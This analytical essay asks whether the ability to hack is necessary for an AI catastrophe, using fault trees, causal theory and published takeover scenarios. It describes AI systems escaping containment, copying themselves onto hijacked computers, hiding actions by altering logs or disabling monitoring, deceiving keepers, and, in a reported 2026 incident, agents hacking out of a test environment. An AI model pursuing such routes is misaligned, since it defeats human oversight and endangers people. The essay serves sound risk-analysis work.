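# Is hacking necessary for AI to cause a catastrophe?

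## What counts as hacking, and how it entered accounts of AI catastrophe

Researchers have written many accounts of how an advanced AI system could kill or disempower large numbers of people. In many of them, the system breaks into computers to escape its developer, steal money or computing power, or seize machinery. It is unclear whether the danger would disappear, shrink, or stay about the same if AI systems could never break into computers.

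An AI system could cause the same blackout with or without hacking. In one case, it finds a flaw in the software of a power company's control room, gets in and opens the circuit breakers. In the other, the company has already put the system in charge of the control room because it balances the load more cheaply than the staff did, and the system opens the breakers. Only the first case involves hacking, so better security against intruders would prevent only that one.

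People have already carried out the first kind of attack without AI. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes research on AI risk, cites a 2016 Russian hack that caused blackouts in Ukraine. Those blackouts were not a global catastrophe, so it matters how "catastrophe" is defined.

### Catastrophe, extinction and disempowerment

A catastrophe is serious harm on a global scale. The researcher Kaj Sotala sets the threshold at ten million deaths, which is a workable measure. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. People may survive such a loss of control, perhaps even in comfort.

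The role of hacking can differ between these outcomes. A months-long blackout across several continents might kill ten million people as water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries failed, but still leave billions alive under working governments. To cause extinction, an attack would also have to kill people who don't depend on a power grid, so a break-in would have to lead to something else, such as the use of a weapon.

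AI systems may disempower humans without any attack. In one story from 80,000 Hours, governments and companies give AI systems goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer complaints about crime, instead of the things people care about. Firms and states that refuse to automate fall behind. The systems become harder to understand and correct, partly because they learn to prevent changes to their goals. In the milder ending, humans survive but lose all influence over their lives to systems they installed themselves. In the harsher ending, the systems move against humanity, "perhaps with cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons, or by hiring or coercing people", so hacking is one of several possible methods.

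### Hacking in the narrow and the broad sense

Hacking, or cyber-offence, is gaining or using access to computer systems by technical means and without authorisation. Examples include exploiting a software flaw and planting malicious code in a program that other people will install. Authorised access, by contrast, is access that the people responsible for a system have given to the AI.

Whether an AI has hacked a system depends on whether it had permission for the access it used, not on its purpose. If a power company lets an AI run its control room and the AI blacks out cities against the company's wishes, that is sabotage by an insider, because the AI used access the company gave it. If the company had only let the AI read the sensors, and the AI had found a way to send commands to the breakers, it would have hacked the system.

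A broader definition of hacking also includes tricking people into giving access. The usual example is phishing, in which a fake message lures someone into handing over a password. Another is impersonating a manager on the phone. Expert usage is not settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, excludes attacks that work purely by deceiving people from the scope of its chapter on cyberattacks, but lists phishing in that chapter's table of cyber threats for comparison.

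Whether hacking seems necessary depends partly on how the word is defined. Suppose an AI talks an engineer into revealing a password. In the broad sense, the AI has hacked the company. In the narrow sense, it has used deception instead of hacking at that step, which is evidence that it could manage without hacking. A writer can make hacking look indispensable just by defining it to include every dishonest way of getting into a computer. The narrow sense is therefore the better default, and the wider one can be called "hacking in the broad sense".

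It also matters whether an AI system hacks without anyone directing it to or people hack with its help. The cyberattack chapter in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mainly covers people hacking with AI. It describes a case from November 2025 in which an AI developer reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion, with humans stepping in only at critical decisions.

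According to the same chapter, from February 2026, nobody had reported a real-world attack that was autonomous from start to finish. That changed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated software environment reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI worked out only afterwards that its agents had done it.

People may also hack an AI developer to steal an AI and run it without the developer's safeguards, or to tamper with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a worry that intruders could train hidden objectives into a model, giving a small group covert influence over it, though it adds that nobody has established whether this would work in practice. Arguments about hacking as a step towards catastrophe mostly concern an AI that does the hacking itself. But human hackers could put a dangerous AI somewhere it would otherwise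 have had to break into, and the AI might then do harm without breaking into anything.

### Misalignment, weights and loss of control

An AI system is misaligned if it has goals that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. Misalignment can arise by accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

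A model is made up of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone who copies them can run it on suitable hardware. A thief trying to steal an AI and an AI trying to escape its developer's computers both have to get the weights out.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems must have capabilities that could undermine human control and a tendency to use them that way, and people must deploy them where they "have or can gain the access and opportunity to cause harm". The phrase "have or can gain" covers both versions of the blackout.

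The same chapter tabulates seven capabilities that bear on loss of control:

- acting autonomously on long plans
- deception
- inferring what other people believe
- awareness of its own situation
- evading oversight
- persuasion
- making and maintaining copies of itself

Hacking has no row of its own, but this means little because the table is openly incomplete and an AI might well evade oversight or copy itself by hacking. The accompanying text also lists offensive abilities among the ways an AI could stop people from regaining control, and refers readers to the chapter on cyberattacks.

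Other definitions are wider. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes one from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", without any condition on how hard it would be to recover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people passively cede control, and notes that people could also cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. The chapter in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only cases where AI systems actively undermine control.

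*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes adversarial loss of control, where an AI intentionally works against human control, from accidental loss of control. The accidental kind includes cases where a society has relied on AI for so long that it has lost the skills to survive without it, or cannot agree to switch the AI off.

If loss of control includes passive and accidental cases, it does not require hacking, because people can become dependent on AI without anyone breaking into anything. Only the active cases are in dispute. Loss of control is also distinct from catastrophe. Gruetzemacher points out that even an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction or catastrophe, though he expects the resulting futures to be permanently worse than they could have been.

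### How hacking became a standard step

Much of the modern picture of AI catastrophe goes back to *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. In the sixth chapter, he asks how such an intellect, starting only as software, could take control of the world, and he lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help. An ability counts as a superpower only if it far exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter.

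| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning human support; persuading its keepers to let it out |
| Hacking | Taking computing power and money; escaping confinement; hijacking infrastructure and military robots |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance systems and spacecraft |
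| Economic productivity | Earning money to buy influence, services and hardware |

Bostrom uses "hacking" narrowly, to mean finding and exploiting security flaws, and puts deception under social manipulation. Hacking has the most varied uses of any skill on his list, but the other skills can serve nearly all the same purposes. For example, an AI can earn money instead of stealing it, and can persuade someone to release it from confinement.

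His takeover scenario has the same structure. Researchers build an AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent. It then prepares in secret, and finally acts in the open. Hacking appears in the secret phase, each time as one option among others. An AI on an isolated computer may persuade its keepers to connect it to the internet or hack its way out. When it needs to act in the physical world, it may take over robots and automated laboratories by hacking, recruit human helpers, or pay for services.

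Bostrom also retells a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that involves no hacking. An AI with internet access designs DNA sequences, emails them to laboratories that make DNA to order, and pays, blackmails or tricks somebody to get the delivered vials mixed. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones. Bostrom offers the details only as illustration, but they show that his account doesn't require hacking. He also expects an AI that is good enough at improving itself to acquire whatever other skills it needs, so being unable to hack at first would not make an AI safe.

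Some critics reject the premise behind that last point. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He observes that brains grew enormously before humans appeared, without any such gain in power. If Davis is right, a clever enough AI may not always find another way round an obstacle, and particular skills such as hacking matter more than Bostrom's account suggests.

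The philosopher Toby Ord gave hacking a much larger part in *The Precipice* (2020), in a passage that also appeared in Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020). Ord wants to show that an AI more capable than humans in almost every domain could seize power without robots. His sequence runs as follows:

1. The AI gains access to the internet and hides thousands of backup copies of itself on insecure computers around the world. Ord considers it practically impossible to destroy from this point on, because people would have to erase every hard drive that might hold a copy.
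2. It takes over millions of unsecured machines and joins them into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that work under one command. This gives it computing power.
3. It gets money by hacking the bank accounts on those machines, and human helpers through blackmail, propaganda or payment from the stolen funds.
4. It escalates again, from the strength of a well-resourced criminal underworld to a level at which it can overpower humanity.

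Ord stresses that the first three steps are not mysterious, since human criminals have done all of them over the internet. But an AI would also have to move its own program between computers, which the criminals did not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges current models too large and resource-intensive to embed inside malware, which suggests that an ordinary office computer would be poorly suited to running one.

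The first three steps consist largely of hacking. Ord names several ways to make the fourth and last escalation, and only one of them, taking over most of the world's computers, is itself a hack. In the others, the AI uses the stolen computing power to raise its own intelligence, invents new weapons or economic technologies, manipulates the leaders of major powers, or has human followers use weapons of mass destruction. So hacking supplies the AI with resources, but the decisive harm usually comes from something else. Ord calls the sequence an "illustrative pathway" and a lower bound on what is possible. It is evidence that hacking could bring an AI much closer to causing a catastrophe, but it leaves open whether an AI could get as far by other means.

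Hacking has remained prominent since then. An 80,000 Hours article lists it first among seven ways an AI could gain power, followed by money, persuasion, social influence, new technology, self-improvement and destructive capacity, but does not say which an AI would be most likely to use. The article cites Stuxnet, a virus that destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges in 2010 although they had no connection to the internet. It also cites an expert who said that professional security testers frequently get into their clients' systems, including those of banks and national energy grids. It suggests that a highly advanced AI could probably hack "almost any system on Earth". The testers' record makes this forecast more plausible but does not establish that an AI could hack nearly every system. In the article's second story, adapted from Bostrom, the developers themselves connect the AI to the internet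 after it has passed every safety test, and it secretly makes a weapon, perhaps a biological one, that kills everyone.

### Three possible answers

The claim that hacking matters to AI catastrophe could mean three things. Hacking might be necessary, so that an AI that could not hack could not cause a catastrophe, whatever its other abilities. It might be sufficient, so that an AI that could hack well enough would need no other special ability. Or it might be accelerating, so that a catastrophe could happen without hacking but would happen sooner or be more likely with it.

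More than one of these can be true, because an AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways. If an AI is confined to a well-guarded computer and its keepers can't be persuaded to release it, exploiting a software flaw may be its only way out. An AI that already runs a power company's control room would not need to hack into it.

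## What it means for a capability to be necessary, sufficient or accelerating

"The AI would need to hack" could mean that hacking is required in one scenario or in every possible scenario, so "necessary", "sufficient" and "accelerating" need exact definitions. Let H be hacking by the AI, and let E be a specified outcome, such as ten million deaths or human extinction. Let K be the background conditions, such as how well people secure their computers and how much authority they have already given to AI systems.

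- Hacking is necessary for E, given K, if E never happens without H.
- Hacking is sufficient for E, given K, if H always brings about E and the AI needs no further capability.
- Hacking is accelerating for E, given K, if E can happen without H, but the probability of E by some date is higher with H than without it, and is lower for no date.

The comparison in the last definition changes only hacking. For a given outcome and set of background conditions, hacking can't be both necessary and accelerating, because it is necessary only if the outcome can't happen without it and accelerating only if the outcome can. It could be sufficient in either case.

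### One route or every route

A route is one complete chain of steps from an AI's starting position to catastrophe. Hacking is necessary in a route if the rest of the chain fails without it. It is necessary for catastrophe only if it is necessary in every route.

One credible route to catastrophe without hacking disproves the claim that every route needs hacking, but other routes may still need it. If Yudkowsky's scenario with mail-order DNA could work, then hacking is not necessary in every route. Ord's botnet scenario would still depend on hacking, and better computer security would still stop it.

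The counterexample has to cover every step, though. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break a typical extinction route into a chain that runs from a hazard through large-scale spread and failed intervention to failed recovery, and they insist that each link needs its own argument. A story in which an AI "acquires a thousand data centres" and then does harm by lawful means may leave out the hacking it used to acquire them.

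The outcome also has to stay the same, because a hack-free route to disempowerment leaves open whether an AI could cause extinction without hacking.

### Causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient

Many ordinary causes are neither necessary nor sufficient for their effects. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) gives the example of a house fire that experts trace to a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler. But without the short circuit, those other conditions would not have started a fire.

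Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition, which is short for an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". In his formal version, a factor A is an INUS condition of a result if the result happens exactly when

(A and X) or Y

is true, while neither A alone nor X alone is enough. Here X stands for the other conditions that A needs, such as the flammable material and the missing sprinkler. Y stands for all the other ways of getting the same result. Mackie requires each combination to be minimal, meaning that it has no redundant members.

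An AI could black out a city by hacking into the power company's control room. The hack would work only if the breakers obey commands from software and no engineer can override them in time. Hacking would not be necessary if the power company had already put the AI in charge.

A "necessary part" in Mackie's sense may still be replaceable, because another factor might combine with the same remaining conditions to produce the effect. For example, the breakers would respond to the AI's commands in the same way if it had obtained a password by deception. Mackie quotes the philosopher Michael Scriven, who describes a cause as one of a set of possible factors, any one of which would meet the effect's need for a factor from that set. An AI may therefore need access to a control room without needing to get it by hacking or any other particular method.

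The answer also depends on the set of cases being compared, which Mackie calls the causal field. He observes that "What causes influenza?" is an incomplete question. Someone asking it may want to know what separates people who catch influenza from everyone else, or may take for granted that the virus is present and want to know why only some people fall ill. Similarly, the ability to hack may distinguish dangerous AI systems from harmless ones in well-guarded data centres, but much less well among all AI systems. Two people can disagree about whether hacking is necessary just because they have different groups of systems in mind.

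Mackie's account also implies that a single incident can prove little about whether a capability is necessary. Roughly, a short circuit caused a particular fire if it occurred, the other conditions it needed to start the fire were present, and no other combination of conditions sufficient for the fire was present. Investigators could therefore be right that a hack caused a particular blackout even if the AI could have caused it in several other ways.

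INUS conditions have limits as a theory of causation. They refine an older idea, that causes are whatever their effects regularly follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) describes how such theories lost ground after David Lewis proposed in 1973 to analyse causes by asking what would have happened without them. One standard objection is that a cock's crow regularly comes before sunrise but doesn't cause it. A limitation that matters more for hacking is that these theories only cover factors that together guarantee an effect. Describing a capability that only makes a catastrophe more likely requires probabilities.

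### Fault trees and cut sets

Safety engineers use a similar structure, called a fault tree, and attach probabilities to it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of fault trees to a study of nuclear reactors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. A fault tree starts from an unwanted "top event", such as damage to a reactor's core, and works down to the events that could produce it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events that are each enough on their own.

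A cut set is a group of basic events that together produce the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event would leave a group that no longer produces the top event, so a minimal cut set is the engineering equivalent of Mackie's minimal sufficient condition. Once analysts have listed all the minimal cut sets, they can use the list to determine the role of hacking.

| Where hacking appears | Its role |
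|---|---|
| In every minimal cut set | Necessary in every route |
| In some sets, together with other events | Makes the outcome more probable, but the outcome can happen without it |
| As a set of its own | Sufficient |
| In none | No role |

The analyst crosses out every set that contains hacking to see which sets would remain if AI systems could never hack. If persuasion can substitute for hacking, for example, one of the remaining sets will be identical to a crossed-out set except that it contains persuasion instead of hacking.

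The list depends on which conditions the analyst treats as background. If the breakers in every power station obey remote commands, an analyst may treat this as a fixed fact and leave it out of the tree. If the analyst moves enough other conditions into the background too, hacking is the only condition left in its set and counts as sufficient. Claims that hacking is sufficient therefore mean little unless the analyst states the background conditions.

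### Where hacking fits in Barrett and Baum's model

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) applies fault trees to AI takeover. In the model, people build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, and it becomes superintelligent, gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and uses that advantage to cause a global catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself catastrophic. Their model therefore does not count a comfortable but permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe, although it would be an existential one.

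An AND gate joins six conditions, so the catastrophe requires all of them. Barrett and Baum do not treat hacking separately, so the right-hand column below is an inference from how they describe each condition.

| Condition | Could hacking help bring it about? |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | No |
| People create a seed AI | Perhaps, if the seed AI's special talent is taking over networked computers |
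| Containment fails | Yes, through escape or the seizure of hardware |
| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | Perhaps, if an intruder tampers with the goals |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | No |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | Not directly |

Hacking is most obviously relevant to containment. Barrett and Baum use this term for both limits on an AI's self-improvement and barriers around an AI that is already superintelligent. An AI might get past the limits on self-improvement by using more hardware, developing faster hardware or writing better software. It could get more hardware by hacking into other people's computers, but it could improve its own software without hacking.

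A superintelligent AI is uncontained either because its developers never tried to contain it or because it escapes. Examples of escape drawn from Bostrom include persuading or tricking the gatekeepers, affecting the outside world by some means the designers overlooked, and faking a malfunction so that somebody switches the barriers off. An exploited software flaw might count as an overlooked means, while the other two methods rely on influencing people.

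The seed AI may also depend on hacking. Barrett and Baum describe one that is worse than humans at most things but better at taking control of networked systems, copying itself and coordinating the copies. Such a system could become superintelligent by hacking. But the model also allows for several other kinds of seed AI, including one that emulates a human brain.

In each of these places, hacking is one of several alternatives under an OR gate, so some routes through the model don't need it. It isn't sufficient either, because a successful break-in leaves the conditions about goals unmet. But if an analyst assumes the other five conditions are met, a hack that let a superintelligent AI escape could be enough to meet the sixth.

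This is evidence about how the model is built, not about the world. Barrett and Baum drew its structure from published writing on superintelligence, so its alternatives to hacking are the ones those writers had thought of. The model covers only AI that improves itself to superintelligence, not people who misuse weaker systems. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where both worked, notes that future research would have to supply them before anyone could estimate how much a given safety measure helps.

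Even the structure is uncertain in places. It includes catch-all branches for possibilities that nobody has identified yet. Two gates are marked "AND/OR?" because it is unclear whether an AI's goals are safe only if several safety measures work or if any one of them does. The description of containment is ambiguous too. According to one sentence, containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* the barriers around a superintelligence do. According to the next, the AI gains its decisive advantage if it becomes superintelligent *and* is not contained. This matters for hacking because stopping a superintelligent AI from breaking out could prevent the catastrophe if both safeguards have to fail, but not if either failure is enough.

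### A worked example

A capability can be important without being necessary in every route to a catastrophe, as a small example shows. All the probabilities in the example are invented, and the basic events are independent of one another. Suppose there are only three routes to a catastrophe, and the probability that an AI is able to hack is 0.5.

| Route | What it needs | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|---|
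| A | Hacking and event a (probability 0.04) | {hacking, a} |
| B | Event b (0.02) | {b} |
| C | Event c (0.02), and either hacking or persuasion (0.4) | {hacking, c} and {persuasion, c} |

Event b might be a disaster caused by an AI that already has authorised access. In route C, the AI must get into some system, and can do so in either of two ways.

If hacking is certain to be available, a catastrophe happens unless a, b and c all fail to occur. The risk is

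1 − (0.96 × 0.98 × 0.98) = 7.8%.

If hacking is impossible, route A is closed, and route C works only when c and persuasion are both present, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. The risk is

1 − (0.98 × 0.992) = 2.8%.

Since hacking is available half the time, the overall risk is the average of these two, or 5.3%.

Hacking is necessary only in route A, but removing it lowers the risk from 5.3% to 2.8%, a fall of about 47%. Hacking therefore matters even though a catastrophe can happen through route B without it.

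Engineers have several importance measures for this purpose. Birnbaum importance is the risk when an event is certain minus the risk when it is impossible, which here is 5.0 percentage points. Risk reduction worth is the present risk divided by the risk without the event. It is 1.9 here, and is useful for estimating how much perfect security would help. Risk achievement worth is the risk when the event is certain divided by the present risk. It is 1.5 here, and is useful for estimating what would happen if every AI system learned to hack.

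Counting every catastrophe in which hacking could have played a part can overstate its contribution. In the example, a complete cut set containing hacking is present in 56% of catastrophes, but only 47% of catastrophes would not have happened without hacking. The rest of the 56% would have happened anyway, through persuasion or event b.

The 47% figure also depends on how often persuasion works as a substitute for hacking. Removing hacking would cut the risk by 59% if persuasion never worked, and by only 33% if it always worked. Blocking persuasion alone lowers the risk only from 5.3% to 4.9%, because an AI that can hack doesn't need persuasion. Blocking both lowers it to 2.0%, a larger drop than the two separate reductions combined. When one capability can replace another, blocking either one reduces the risk more if the other is also blocked.

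### Hacking and speed

The example leaves out time. A capability may matter because it brings a catastrophe closer, and a hazard rate is a convenient way to represent this. It is the rate at which a catastrophe arrives, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the rate stays constant at λ per year, the probability of a catastrophe within T years is

1 − e^(−λT).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rate is 1% a year without hacking and 3% a year with it. Over five years, the risk is 4.9% without hacking and 13.9% with it.

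| Length of the dangerous period | Risk at 1% a year | Risk at 3% a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.9% | 13.9% | 2.9 |
| 50 years | 39% | 78% | 2.0 |
| 200 years | 86% | 99.8% | 1.2 |
| Without end | approaches 100% | approaches 100% | approaches 1 |

If the danger never ends, hacking affects only when the catastrophe happens, not whether it does. It shortens the average wait from 100 years to 33, which is still a large loss to the people who would have lived in the years between.

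Speed therefore matters most to the final outcome when something will later end the danger. Suppose that an AI would cause a catastrophe in year three if it could hack and in year eight if it couldn't, and that reliable defences will be ready in year five. The catastrophe would then happen only if the AI could hack, whereas without the defences, hacking would only bring it forward by five years. So a capability that only accelerates a catastrophe in the long run can be necessary for one before a given date. Speed can also affect the final outcome when defences improve gradually. If the hazard rate falls towards zero quickly enough, there is some chance that the catastrophe never happens, and a higher rate early on reduces that chance.

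### Limits of the method

Real routes are not independent. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current risk models assume independence, and that this is "rarely justified". Capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Accounting for these links soon becomes laborious, because the number of pairs that might be related grows from 10 with five quantities to 45 with ten.

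The direction of the error depends on how the events combine. In the worked example, suppose event a has a probability of 8% when the AI can hack and 0% when it can't, so its average is still 4%. The two things required for route A then tend to occur together, and the overall risk rises from 5.3% to 7.2%. Suppose instead that a is independent again, but only an AI that can hack can persuade, and persuasion is still available 40% of the time overall. The AI is then more likely to lack both of the substitutes in route C, and the overall risk falls from 5.3% to 4.9%.

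Because capabilities are related, finding out that an AI can't hack also has different implications from preventing it from hacking. Poor hacking may be a sign of poor abilities in general, in which case the AI is probably bad at persuasion too. But if a developer blocks only the hacking abilities of a highly capable AI, it can still be good at persuasion.

Lists of routes are also incomplete. Jackson and colleagues write that because analysts can model only a fraction of the possible scenarios, many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on risk. They consider such estimates useful for comparing safety measures, but less suitable for setting thresholds or giving assurances of safety.

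Overlooking a route to catastrophe distorts hacking's estimated share of the risk more than the estimated number of percentage points it adds. Suppose someone discovers a fourth route in the example, with a probability of 5% and no hacking involved. The share of the risk that would disappear without hacking drops from 47% to 24%, while the absolute reduction only drops from 2.5 percentage points to 2.4. So a claim that blocking hacking would lower the risk by a certain number of percentage points is safer than a claim that hacking accounts for half of it.

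Analysts are probably more likely to miss routes to catastrophe that don't involve hacking than routes that do. A break-in is a distinct event, so it is easier to draw in a tree than a gradual transfer of authority. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, systems that contain AI can also become dangerous even when every component works as intended. A tree of broken parts and defeated barriers has no obvious place for an AI that causes harm through access it was given.

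The way analysts classify risks can also hide the role of hacking. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, models six catastrophic risks separately, including cyber offence, sudden loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. If an AI hacks its way out of a laboratory and then seizes power, the episode fits most naturally under loss of control. The size of a "cyber" category is therefore a poor guide to how much of the total risk involves hacking.

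Whether a capability is necessary also depends on how well the world is defended, and defences change. Jackson and colleagues criticise risk models that show one likely attack against one fixed set of defences, because real attackers and defenders respond to each other. Removing hacking from a tree without changing any other number leaves out these responses. If companies trusted their computer security enough to give AI systems more authority, event b in the example might become more likely. If its probability rose from 2% to 4%, the risk without hacking would be 4.8%, and most of the benefit of blocking hacking would be lost.

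Better defences against other routes can even make hacking necessary. If staff learned to resist persuasion completely, and companies stopped giving AI systems the access that makes event b possible, the only cut sets left in the example would be {hacking, a} and {hacking, c}. Every remaining route would then require a hack, even though the AI itself had not changed. The total risk would fall to 3.0%, and perfect computer security would eliminate what remained.

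## Whether the main arguments for existential risk depend on hacking

The example above used invented routes and numbers, but we can apply the same test to the published arguments for existential risk by removing hacking from their premises and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the case in six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He argues that by 2070:

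1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people and the world.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
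4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, for example more than a trillion dollars' worth in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Hacking isn't mentioned in any of the premises, only in the explanation of "advanced capabilities" in premise 1. An AI has these if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion. He gives a similar list without hacking in his introduction. An AI that was excellent at science, engineering and persuasion but bad at hacking would therefore still fit premise 1.

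Carlsmith deliberately sets this threshold low. He says he leans towards conditions that are necessary for danger rather than sufficient, and he doubts that any good capability threshold is both. Some systems that meet his definition may be too weak to threaten humanity, so a later step in the argument could still depend on hacking.

If AI systems couldn't hack, the premises about incentives, alignment and the badness of disempowerment would barely change. The change would mainly weaken premises 4 and 5, because people could more easily stop an AI that was seeking power. Carlsmith contrasts two cases. In one, a laboratory notices that an AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. In the other, an AI has hacked into an unknown number of computers and copied itself onto them, and may be very hard to eradicate. Without hacking, people would probably be able to shut down more of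 these attempts, as in the first case.

Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 5% that all six premises are true, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier ones, so he multiplies them to get the overall figure. If removing hacking halved the probability of premise 5 and changed nothing else, the original 5% would become 2.5%. The halving is only an illustration, since Carlsmith doesn't estimate how much of the risk involves hacking. He also notes that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, so his estimate is a lower bound.

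### Other ways to gain the same power

Hacking is one of eleven factors and mechanisms that Carlsmith lists when discussing how AI systems might compete with humans for power. He writes that several routes to power would "proceed more smoothly" for an AI that could hack very easily, but adds that a power-seeking AI need not be skilled at it. How much hacking would help depends on the computer defences of the time, which other AI systems may have improved.

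Carlsmith lists other ways an AI could get most of what it could gain by hacking. The last column of the table below follows his list, except for the entry on authorised control, which is an inference from how companies already use automation.

| What the AI needs | How hacking could provide it | How else the AI could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Taking over other people's machines | Buying, renting or manufacturing it |
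| Money | Stealing it from accounts | Investing, selling goods and services, influencing wealthy people |
| Human labour | Stealing secrets to use for blackmail | Payment, promises, persuasion, physical threats |
| Factories, vehicles and power grids | Seizing control of them remotely | Authorised control |
| Destructive capacity | Hijacking existing weapons | Developing new weapons |

An AI that relied on these substitutes instead of hacking would tend to gain power more slowly, and people would have more chances to notice. It would have to earn money before it could buy computing power, and Carlsmith points out that a factory for making computer chips costs billions of dollars. Inventing a weapon may require laboratories, workers and physical experiments. But Carlsmith thinks an AI could also gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services, and it would then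 have less to hide.

Of Carlsmith's mechanisms, secrecy looks the hardest to separate from hacking. An AI that was secretly building weapons or training another AI would probably need false identities, hidden payments and unmonitored computers. But most of this is fraud, such as opening a bank account under a false name, which deceives the bank without breaking into its computers. Carlsmith's examples of concealment are working where there is little monitoring, hiding behind a shell company and impersonating humans, none of which requires hacking in the narrow sense.

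Hacking is harder to avoid when an AI has to hide what it does on its developer's own machines. If the developer logs every command, the AI may have to alter the logs or disable the monitoring, and doing either without permission is hacking. But an AI can hide its aims without hacking if it waits to act on them. Carlsmith observes that a misaligned AI may behave well long after deployment because openly seeking power isn't yet worth the risk. Such an AI has nothing incriminating in its logs, but it must rely on its ordinary work to gain more power.

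An AI could more easily gain social influence without hacking. A stolen account would help, because people are more likely to believe a false announcement if it comes from a government agency's real account. But an AI could also lobby, campaign for a candidate or steer a field of research by publishing and talking to people. If an AI persuades engineers to adopt software that contains a hidden way into their systems, and later uses it, the AI has still hacked them. Influence can replace hacking only when people's own decisions are enough to give the AI what it needs.

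Copies of an AI need to hack to coordinate only if the developer has cut them off from one another. Hacking could speed up technology development by giving an AI other people's designs, but it can't replace the experiments needed to turn a new design into something that works.

Like coordination, most hacks can't disempower anyone by themselves. Even if hacking matters more than most of these other abilities, it may still be replaceable.

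### Whether seeking power would be worth the risk

Being unable to hack could also affect whether an AI tries to seize power in the first place. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith examines when an AI would "go rogue", meaning that it seeks power in harmful ways that nobody intended. He says that some of his earlier work was too vague about this, and he now groups the prerequisites under three headings:

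- **Agency:** the AI can make plans and stick to them, its plans drive its behaviour, and it considers plans that involve going rogue.
- **Motivation:** the AI cares about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it.
- **Incentives:** going rogue is better, by the AI's own standards, than the best alternative.

The ability to hack is not on the list, but it can affect the incentives. Carlsmith's example is an employee considering stealing about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have lied and stolen, and will have to live abroad under a false identity. If she fails, she may go to prison. Her alternative is to keep her job. If she couldn't hack, she would need another way to steal the money, and she might stay honest if the odds were worse.

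A simple way to write the comparison is that an AI goes rogue if

p(A − I) + (1 − p)F > S.

Here p is the probability of success, A is how much the AI values the power it would gain, and I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed. F is the value it places on failure, and S is the value of its best alternative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 100, I is 5, F is 0 and S is 60. Going rogue is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60/95, or about 63%. An AI with an 80% chance of success with hacking and a 50% chance without it would go rogue only if it could hack. Hacking would therefore be necessary for this AI to cause a catastrophe, even though an attempt without hacking would have a 50% chance of success.

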